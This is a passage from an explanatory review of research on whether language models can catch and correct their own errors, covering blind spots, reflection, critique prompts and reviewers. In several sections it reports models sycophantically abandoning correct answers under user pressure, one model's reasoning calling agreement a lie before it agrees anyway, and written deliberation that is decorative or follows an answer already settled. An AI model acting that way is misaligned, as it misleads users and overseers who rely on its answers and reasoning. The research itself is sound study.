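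A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence than the word counts. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning text, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9% before training. Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more math. Its accuracy on errors in users' messages also fell, from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a minor part of the measured reduction in the blind spot.

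Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and sometimes did better with errors in their own replies. The 64.5% average therefore probably overstates the problem for models that reason before they answer, although a model can reflect at length and still repeat its mistake.

Tsui also looked for the effect of the speaker's role inside two small models. Tsui averaged the difference in internal activity between the two placements of an error, then subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. This raised the share of grade-school errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So the model's handling of its own words holds back some corrections. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this part of the activity, so "Wait" must work mainly in another way.

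### Does writing an error hide it?

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that generating a token makes a model less able to detect an error in it. Each new token changes the model's internal state, which shapes the next token. Their theory describes how a small disturbance changes from step to step using one number, ρ, the spectral radius of the matrix that maps the disturbance at one step to the next.

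If ρ is below 1, the disturbance caused by an error fades and the error stands out. If ρ is 1 or more, the disturbance persists or grows, and the model's later predictions shift to fit the error, so it no longer looks unlikely. On this account, an error in a user's message does not have this effect because it enters as fixed text.

The reported values are 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. But the training-data explanation predicts the same pattern.

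Petrova and Vejsiu's theory has serious problems. In this theory, a word such as "Wait" works if its effect on the internal state, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). In their proof, they first derive the opposite condition, that κ must be smaller, and then reverse it without a valid reason. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word should work, but the theory places the blind spot at these values. To reproduce the "Wait" result, they set ρ to 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot.

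Self-Correction Bench inserted errors into the model's reply, so the model never generated them. A theory about the act of generating tokens can't easily explain why the model misses them. The theory is still only a proposal, and the evidence for the training-data explanation is much better.

### Gaps that the author and the critic share

In self-critique, the same model writes and critiques the answer, so a false belief that led to the answer can also lead the model to approve it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom retract wrong answers, and fail to do so when they internally treat the answer as correct. Changing this internal belief changed how often they retracted answers, which is good evidence that the belief was a cause.

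A model also repeats errors when it answers the same question again from scratch. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, from 2026, tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. Across four sets of questions, the errors in two separate answers had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same model, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Shared knowledge is one possible cause, but poorly designed questions could also push answers in the same direction.

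Different models often share gaps in knowledge too. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they come from the same developer or are both accurate overall. A reviewer built on a different model is therefore less independent than it seems.

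However, these studies compare answers with other answers, while a critic has an answer to check. That helps if checking the answer is easier than producing it.

### When checking is easier than answering

Boolean formulas, like those in the satisfiability tests, are much easier to check than to solve. Thirty variables can be set in over a billion ways, but a checker can reject a proposed setting by finding one clause it violates. For example, if a clause requires that x3 be true or x8 be false, a proposal that makes x3 false and x8 true fails, and the checker has located the error at that clause.

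Suppose a model states that a minor nineteenth-century painter was born in Ghent. Nothing in that answer shows whether it is right. To check it from memory, the model has to know where the painter was born, which is what the question asked.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference, known as the generation–verification gap. They had models write 128 answers to each question and judge every one, then calculated:

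gap = accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check − accuracy of all its answers

A gap of zero means that the model's checking adds nothing. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2-72B got 8.8% right at first and gained 17.0 percentage points by keeping only the answers it approved. The three smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing, which suggests that they couldn't check their answers reliably even though checking a sudoku only requires looking at each row, column and box.

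Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of factual questions correctly, but none of the four models gained even one percentage point on these questions by checking its answers. This fits the earlier finding that revision helps most on puzzles whose answers are easy to check.

A model may still catch some of its factual errors, however, because recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. A model could do neither when the training data covered a fact too little, and could do both when coverage was plentiful. More reasoning didn't close the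 gap between recognition and recall.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues made up the false scores, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, which is closer to self-critique. A model's own wrong answer is already plausible to it, so it may be harder to reject. Self-checking still has the best chance of helping with recall when facts are half-learned. Facts that have changed carry a further risk, since Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on an updated fact often accepted both the old and new answers.

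### What a prompt can and cannot fix

A prompt can get a model to use an ability it already has. If a model would correct an error in someone else's message, then asking it to check its own reply, or even adding "Wait", may be enough to make it correct the same error there. But as Tayal and colleagues pointed out, a prompt can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In that case, asking for more criticism mostly gives the model more chances to change right answers to wrong ones.

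To find out which problem is more common, someone could paste a sample of the model's known mistakes into new conversations without saying who wrote them. Adding correct answers would show how often the model raises false alarms. If the model finds most of the mistakes and leaves the correct answers alone, a better prompt is worth trying. If it misses most of the mistakes, it probably needs outside help, such as a reliable source or a test it can run.

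## Does the content of the critique change the answer?

A model can write a sensible critique and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Comparing accuracy before and after revision can't show whether this happened. Researchers have tested it more directly by counting how often reflection changes an answer, replacing the critique with something else, or reading the model's likely answer from its internal activity while it is still reasoning. Most of these tests involve reasoning models that re-examine their work unprompted, or models that rewrite their own instructions, so they apply only indirectly to asking a model to criticise an answer.

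### How often reflection changes an answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then continue with something like "Wait, let me double-check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the effect of this extra reasoning. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and people who checked 426 of these marks accepted 94% of them. The researchers counted everything between one stated answer and the next as a reflection.

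In more than 90% of the reflections, the model repeated its previous answer or gave another correct version of it. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A fairer measure is the gain in accuracy as a share of the wrong first answers. The table gives averages over the five problem sets, with the last column calculated from the other two.

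| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
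| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

For every 100 wrong first answers, then, the models ended up with 81 to 93 wrong final ones. The improvement is real but small for the number of tokens it takes. These figures may also slightly overstate it, since a right first answer that the marking model misread as wrong would look like a later correction.

The models also reflected most on the problems where their first answers were most often right. Magistral Small stated an answer 9.3 times per solution on MATH500, where its first answer was right 94% of the time, but only 3.9 times on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

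These counts begin at the first full answer, so they miss any checking before it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) includes checks of intermediate results and reports a similar pattern, with about 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirming earlier results. But the few checks that lead to changes can be useful. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 64% of the steps that a reasoning model explicitly corrected were right before the correction, and 84% were right after it. Some of what Kang and colleagues credit to a good first try may therefore come from earlier self-correction.

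### When confirmation is worth something

A model that usually confirms its first answer may still be checking it properly, just as a careful proofreader finds nothing to correct on a clean page. The check is useful if it would catch a mistake and if results get worse without it.

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first stated answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then trained a small classifier to identify problems where reflection seemed likely to help, and let the model continue to a third stated answer on those. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and still saved about a quarter of the tokens.

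Removing reflections more selectively did less harm to accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, targeted reflections that only reaffirm what the model has already written. They noticed that the first word of such a reflection, often "Wait", tends to have a low probability, so they blocked "Wait" whenever its probability was low. Solutions became 8% to 19% shorter across five models, with almost no change in accuracy.

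This is consistent with Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" helps, since every answer in Tsui's test contained an error. Liu and colleagues removed the word mostly where the model had no strong tendency to reconsider.

Reflective text also seems to help as training material. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of them, cutting each solution off after the first statement of the answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two small models on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, even though they saw half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for 0.3. The longer solutions may help because they show several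 routes to the same answer.

Training on examples of successful correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions to problems and varied the share of solutions that included a correction from 0% to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B followed a wrong answer with a right one only 5% to 6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B about 4% of the time. Neither rate trended upward as the share increased. Tsui had found that training on reasoning text made Llama much better at correcting planted errors, so perhaps a model can learn the habit of reconsidering more easily than the ability to find its own mistakes.

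### Whether a model uses its own checks

One can test whether a check would have caught a mistake by creating the mistake. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed numbers in a model's reasoning and measured how much the probability of its original final answer moved. They did this for each step twice, once with all the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two effects:

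score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The second half of the formula makes it fair to checks that confirm earlier work. If the earlier work is right, a correct check adds little, so removing it should change little. But if the earlier work is wrong and the check is right, a model that uses the check should correct its answer.

Some models didn't use their self-checks. In one example, the check still gave the right result after the researchers had altered the earlier numbers, but the model ignored it and answered wrongly. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it changes the answer's probability by an average of half a percentage point or less (a score of at most 0.005). On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model from 2026, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by the smaller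 Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were ordinary calculations, so the percentages don't measure how often self-checks in particular are decorative.

The researchers also adjusted a model's internal activity to make it pay more attention to a step, and the model then sometimes used a check it had ignored and corrected the error. So a correct criticism can appear in the text without affecting the answer. However, the researchers supplied a correct check to a model whose earlier work was wrong, so the test doesn't show how often a model would write a correct check after making its own mistake.

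### Critique compared with a plain retry

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether a model's account of its failure helps it do better next time. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write trick questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question a tempting first answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' questions had to be simple and have a tempting wrong answer, and the models were not allowed to copy from published versions of the test.

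Only 59 of the 256 first attempts met the rules. The researchers then told each model which questions it had failed and had it write an explanation, keywords and instructions for improving. The model tried again with each of these in turn, and once more with no advice.

The researchers kept every valid question and replaced only the failed ones, so the share of valid questions could not fall. Averaged over the four kinds of retry, it rose from 23% to 44%, which implies that about 27% of retries succeeded, not much more than the 23% of first attempts that did. Retries did a little worse than first attempts when models had to invent questions (13% against 17%), but better when they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test (44% against 29%).

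When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time (484 of 567 cases). Chance alone would produce about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The excess over chance is reliable, but it is only about 11 points.

Retries with keywords or instructions did not do measurably better than a plain retry with no advice. Retries with an explanation did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not significant for six of the eight models. Plain retries repeated the original kind of failure about as often as retries with advice did.

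In one case, a model chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's best-known questions. On the retry, the model chose the riddle again for the same reason. The model already understood the rule, so reflecting on the rule further did not correct its mistake about what was in the test.

There is reason for caution because the graders were language models, which agreed only moderately with human graders. The models being tested were also told which questions they had answered wrong, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. If anything, knowing which answers were wrong should have made the critique easier to write.

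İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, went further and included a placebo. The experiment used three very small code models and 290 cases in which a model had failed a programming task eight times. Each kind of retry got four more attempts per case:

| What the model saw before trying again | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
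| Its failed program and what happened when it ran | 26 |

(The two middle figures are calculated from the reported differences.) The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, since real test results did far better than filler with the same layout. But they only offset the harm done by showing the model its failed program, so starting afresh would have worked just as well. The effect of content was reversed in a smaller second sample, so its size is uncertain. Test results are also external feedback, not the model's own criticism.

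### When the feedback is wrong

If the content of feedback matters, wrong feedback should do harm. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a method in which a model reads some of its answers alongside the correct ones, comments on what went wrong, and rewrites its prompt. The researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones without telling the model, so it was learning from false feedback.

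Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well after training on the wrong answers as on the right ones. This held for expert science questions, arithmetic with made-up operations, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. But leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in some runs. Melcer and colleagues think that the comments mostly lead to general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, and seldom to lessons from a particular question.

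One set of instructions improved accuracy because of a mistaken critique. Some Web of Lies puzzles don't give enough information to tell whether a person is lying, so the right answer is "unknown". A model's critique wrongly treated one such puzzle as having a definite answer, and the revised instructions told the solver never to answer "unknown". That rule is wrong, but it helped because the solver had been giving that answer too often. A better score is therefore weak evidence that the critique behind it was correct.

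The experiment could easily have missed moderate harm. The main comparisons had 30 runs on each side, which gave about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, and others had only five. The experiment also tested instructions for future questions rather than comments on a particular answer. A wrong comment may do more damage, because the model only has to accept it for the answer to change.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examines whether feedback about a failure leads to a fix for that failure. It uses data from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tries to improve a coding agent by repeatedly editing its code. In most rounds, a model reads the log of a randomly chosen failed task and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent then makes.

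Of 145 such edits, 12 fixed the task that prompted them. Based on how often the same edits fixed the agent's other failures, about 16.4 would have done so if the choice of task made no difference. The shortfall could easily be chance, but the sample was large enough that an increase of eight percentage points in the fix rate would probably have been detected.

The diagnoses may still have been right and the edits useful. The system prompts for general improvements, and the agent that edits the code never sees the failed task. An edit that removed a cause common to every failure would help the task that prompted it no more than it helped the others. The logs rule out only a strong link between the failure that the system examined and the failures that it fixed.

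In a controlled test, the specific failure that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was shown did affect its later answers. The model revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. It then got that question right 20 percentage points more often than when it had seen a different failure of the same type (the plausible range was 8.5 to 31.8 points). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and could have been chance.

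Fixing the targeted question didn't always raise overall accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment, Qwen3-4B fixed the question it had seen 52% of the time and its other failures 27% of the time. Yet its accuracy fell by 19 points on average, because the new instructions made 31% of its right answers wrong. More than half of these new errors were errors of form, such as exceeding the length limit.

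The model also misdiagnosed some simple failures. In some runs, the instructions included a planted rule to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In 6 of 12 diagnoses of such failures, Qwen3-4B wrote that it had not followed the rule, when following it had caused the failure. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem.

### Reading the answer early

If a model's answer is settled before it writes out its deliberation, the deliberation may not fully reflect how the model reached that answer. Researchers test for this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe only learns which patterns of activations tend to go with which answers, and uses them to predict the model's answer.

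*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on a reasoning model's activations to predict which of four options it would finally choose. The training used solutions cut off at random points, so that the probes could make predictions throughout the reasoning. A second language model read the reasoning so far and reported which option, if any, the text had reached. If the probes can predict the answer long before the second model can, the text makes the reasoning model seem undecided when its activations suggest otherwise.

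The gap depended heavily on the questions. On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice with high accuracy almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, some of that model's reasoning came after the probe could predict its answer.

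One MMLU question was about what "New World Order" had meant. The probe gave over 90% confidence to one option from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

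Such visible changes of mind were more common when the model was less settled. In the 215 of 522 MMLU solutions where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, there were 0.020 changes of mind per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the changes are mostly genuine. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but the settled solutions still had nearly half the rate of the others, which suggests that some changes are not genuine.

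The timing was less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing soon after the probe's forecast had shifted, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with how large a shift the researchers required and how many steps they allowed for it to occur. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty in the solution as a whole, but poor evidence that the model has just changed its answer.

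Later reasoning can still be useful when an early forecast is accurate. A doctor's first guess may predict the final diagnosis well, and the tests may still catch the exceptions. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU but lost 3% of the accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by tracking the probability of the answer. It often jumped in a single step and then stayed level, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

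#### Changing the decision from inside

Probes show only that a decision is predictable. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) also tried to change the decision. They studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function, to handle a request. A probe could predict the choice just before the reasoning began, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

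The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, while an unrelated push reversed none. The written reasoning often supported the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool could set the volume, the model normally wrote that it couldn't play songs. After the push, it wrote in its reasoning that the correct response was to set the volume to 100.

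This is good evidence that a model can use its reasoning to justify a decision it should be questioning. But the researchers kept up the push while the model reasoned, so the push may have distorted the reasoning directly. Decisions also don't always form early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe on a different kind of action choice scored only 0.64 to 0.68 over the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about what the text alone would allow, and reached 0.98 at the very end.

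### Critiques that someone asks for

Unprompted reflection and prompted critique tend to fail in different ways. When reasoning models check their work unprompted, they mostly keep their answers, including wrong ones. Asking a model to find problems can instead make it abandon right answers, as Huang and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5. We therefore can't assume that prompted critique will be as harmless or as ineffective as unprompted reflection.

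*Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports that deliberate critiques helped models with training problems they had failed in all four attempts, while spontaneous reflection had not. However, all the critiques came with a verdict on whether the answer was right, and one kind also included the correct answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence for giving models this information than for asking them to criticize themselves.

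Prompted reflection also seems to help more on hard questions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles. Reflection helped most consistently on questions that people had rated as hard, and often did harm when at least half of the model's sampled answers were already right. This agrees with the probe results, but the same pattern would follow from the break-even condition.

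A few experiments have varied the content of a critique while keeping the request for revision. Bilal and colleagues found that small Qwen models usually did slightly better with a critique than with rewriting alone. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0% to 6.7%, or two problems out of 30.

The effect was much larger in *CriticGEC* (2026), which used critiques to correct Chinese grammar. A specially trained critic raised a Qwen3 model's score from 19.0 to 46.4 on a measure that rewards correct edits and penalises unnecessary ones. When the critic only labelled the answer correct or incorrect, the model found slightly more errors but made many more bad edits. Critiques from a Qwen3-8B model with no special training made the results worse than no critique.

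*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compared similarly detailed critiques of models' answers to questions about cause and effect. Some critiques addressed the causal reasoning and others did not, and all were written without access to the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its errors after a causal critique and 34.5% after the other kind, so the content made a clear difference. GPT-5.2 corrected 93.1% and 92.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Any structured critique was apparently enough for the newer model.

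Neither kind of critique led either model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Telling GPT-5.2 that it was incorrect, without giving a critique, fixed 84.5% of its errors but also made 30% of its right answers wrong.

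## What happens when a model is told to attack its answer?

Telling a model that its answer is wrong, as in that last experiment, gives it a claim to agree with as well as a task. Asking it to find faults in an answer has a similar effect, because the request implies that there are some. The model can comply by pointing to a real fault or by inventing one.

The effect shows up in code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one, and asked them whether each program met its stated requirement. They asked for only a yes or no in one prompt and also for a short explanation in another. In the longest prompt, they told the model to explain the problem and write a fix if it answered no. The models misjudged programs more often with the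 more demanding prompts, mainly by reporting errors in correct code. Two of the three steps in the longest prompt describe what to do with a faulty program, which may suggest to the model that the program is faulty.

### Challenges that give no reason

The simplest attack on an answer is to question it. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer. Some challenges just asked "Are you sure?", while in others the user cited a teacher or claimed a PhD in linguistics. The models often switched answers, and accuracy usually fell. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user doubted them, even after saying they were confident. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users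 what they seem to want to hear, whether or not it is right.

These experiments challenge right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge is not evidence that an answer is wrong. Nothing in the prompt indicates that right answers are challenged too.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *Certainty robustness*, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They challenged each first answer in two ways, once mildly and once bluntly.

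| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": repaired / spoiled | Right afterwards | "You are wrong!": repaired / spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 174 | 11 / 14 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 67 | 11 / 30 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 132 | 11 / 93 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 79 | 18 / 14 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers after the mild question but only 23% after the flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 7% after the mild question and 71% after the contradiction. The experiment doesn't explain why the models differ, and Saadat and Nemzer report no margins of error. Still, with differences this large, a critique prompt that is harmless with one model could halve the accuracy of another, so it needs testing on the model it will be used with.

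*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the effect of a challenge from the effect of any information that comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user replied "I think that's wrong" without suggesting another answer, the model corrected 12 wrong answers but changed 71 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 30%. When the user only asked it to answer again and not to change its answer unless sure, it corrected none and changed five right answers to wrong ones. When the user stated the correct answer, it corrected 57 and changed ten right answers to wrong ones. The challenge alone made the model much more likely to change its answer without making the new answer any better.

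### Whether the model redoes the work

The damage from a challenge depends partly on how much the model can write before it settles on an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models one of the 2023 challenges ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") after they had answered multiple-choice questions. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on MMLU with short and long reply limits.

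| Longest reply allowed | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |

The small loss could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B went from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. Lee concludes that short replies mostly hide self-correction, and that tests of sycophancy should allow full replies.

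However, the model had to give its first answer as a single letter, with no working, so the long reply was its first chance to reason about the question. Lee did not test a long second reply without a challenge, which might have helped just as much. The result fits with Tran's, since Tran asked for brief answers to factual questions, which need little reasoning.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with the challenge and again with only the challenge deleted. In one set of problems, the models had to track two counters through repeated rounds of arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies reached the correct conclusion. After a mild objection, the model gave up wrong answers more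 often than right ones, by 65 percentage points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched its answer without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A count of changed answers would not show that Haiku was giving in while the other model was checking its work.

A loop that keeps demanding faults applies more pressure than a single question. The nearest evidence comes from Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, who had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to hold the correct position in 25% of conversations within five turns and 65% within 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51% and 97%. (A few of these failures were cases where the model did not state the correct position even at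 the start.)

Where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, depending on the model. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but its reply agreed with the user and left the note out. A user who brings a new argument every turn is harder to resist than a repeated critique prompt, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often an ordinary critique loop would fail.

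### Approval training as a cause

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, so this training could teach a model to give in.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. In one test, a user disputed the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The versions trained only to predict text gave in 59% to 78% of the time. The finished versions, which had also gone through approval training, gave in 43% to 68% of the time, and each gave in less often than the text-prediction version of the same model. Across three tests of sycophancy,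 approval training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

So approval training may add to the problem, but models show the tendency before that training, perhaps because objections in ordinary text are often followed by concessions. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and approval training may contribute more in commercial models.

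### How many of the flags are true

Even a fairly accurate critic can raise mostly false alarms when most of the answers it reviews are right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and a critic flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 7 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 7 out of 25, or 28%. If half the answers had been wrong, the same critic would have flagged 35 wrong answers and 10 right ones, for a precision of 78%.

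| Wrong answers out of 100 | True flags | False flags | Precision | Right answers before | Right answers if the model acts on every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 18 | 28% | 90 | 79 |
| 50 | 35 | 10 | 78% | 50 | 75 |

The last column generously assumes that every true flag leads to a correct repair, and it also assumes that every false flag spoils a right answer. Even so, the better model loses 11 right answers by acting on the flags, while the weaker one gains 25. The recovery rate is 3.5 times the harm rate, which is below the better model's break-even threshold of 9 but above the weaker model's threshold of 1.

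Low precision has already caused problems in practice. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Invented faults in real reviews

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer that did not exist.

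Some automated reviewers of scientific papers make invalid criticisms far more often than others. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. A language model checked each alleged flaw against the paper and rejected those that were fabricated, misread the paper or made an unreasonable demand. It rejected about 3.6% of the flaws alleged by one system, Reviewer2, and 16.2% of those alleged by another, CycleReviewer. Both figures are lower bounds on the share that were invalid, because the checking model erred toward accepting alleged flaws, especially generic ones.

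Reviewer2 also found the most flaws, catching 64% of the known critical ones, while human reviews caught 31% and CycleReviewer 22%. A critic can therefore be thorough without being careless. However, the list of known flaws came from the reviews themselves. This favours a system that raises many points, because every valid flaw that only it noticed counts as a miss for the others.

Human reviews caught about five percentage points more of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones. The automated systems showed no reliable difference, which suggests they scrutinize papers about equally regardless of quality. However, the human reviews had also influenced which papers were accepted.

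A longer list of suspected faults usually includes more real ones. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to make 713 flawed versions of machine-learning papers, each with one serious error inserted, and asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain it. GPT-5's top three suggestions included the error 19.2% of the time, and its top ten included it 39.1% of the time. If each successful list points to the error once, about one suggestion in 16 identified it in the short lists and one in 26 in the long ones. Some of the other suggestions may be real flaws already in the papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much less with the longer list, from 15.7% to 19.8%.

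### Refute-or-Promote

One way to deal with false alarms is to attack the criticism as well. Agarwal tried this over 31 days on seven targets, including security software and the official standard for the C++ programming language. Language models searched for defects, and other models then tried to prove that each reported defect was not real, which removed a false alarm when they succeeded.

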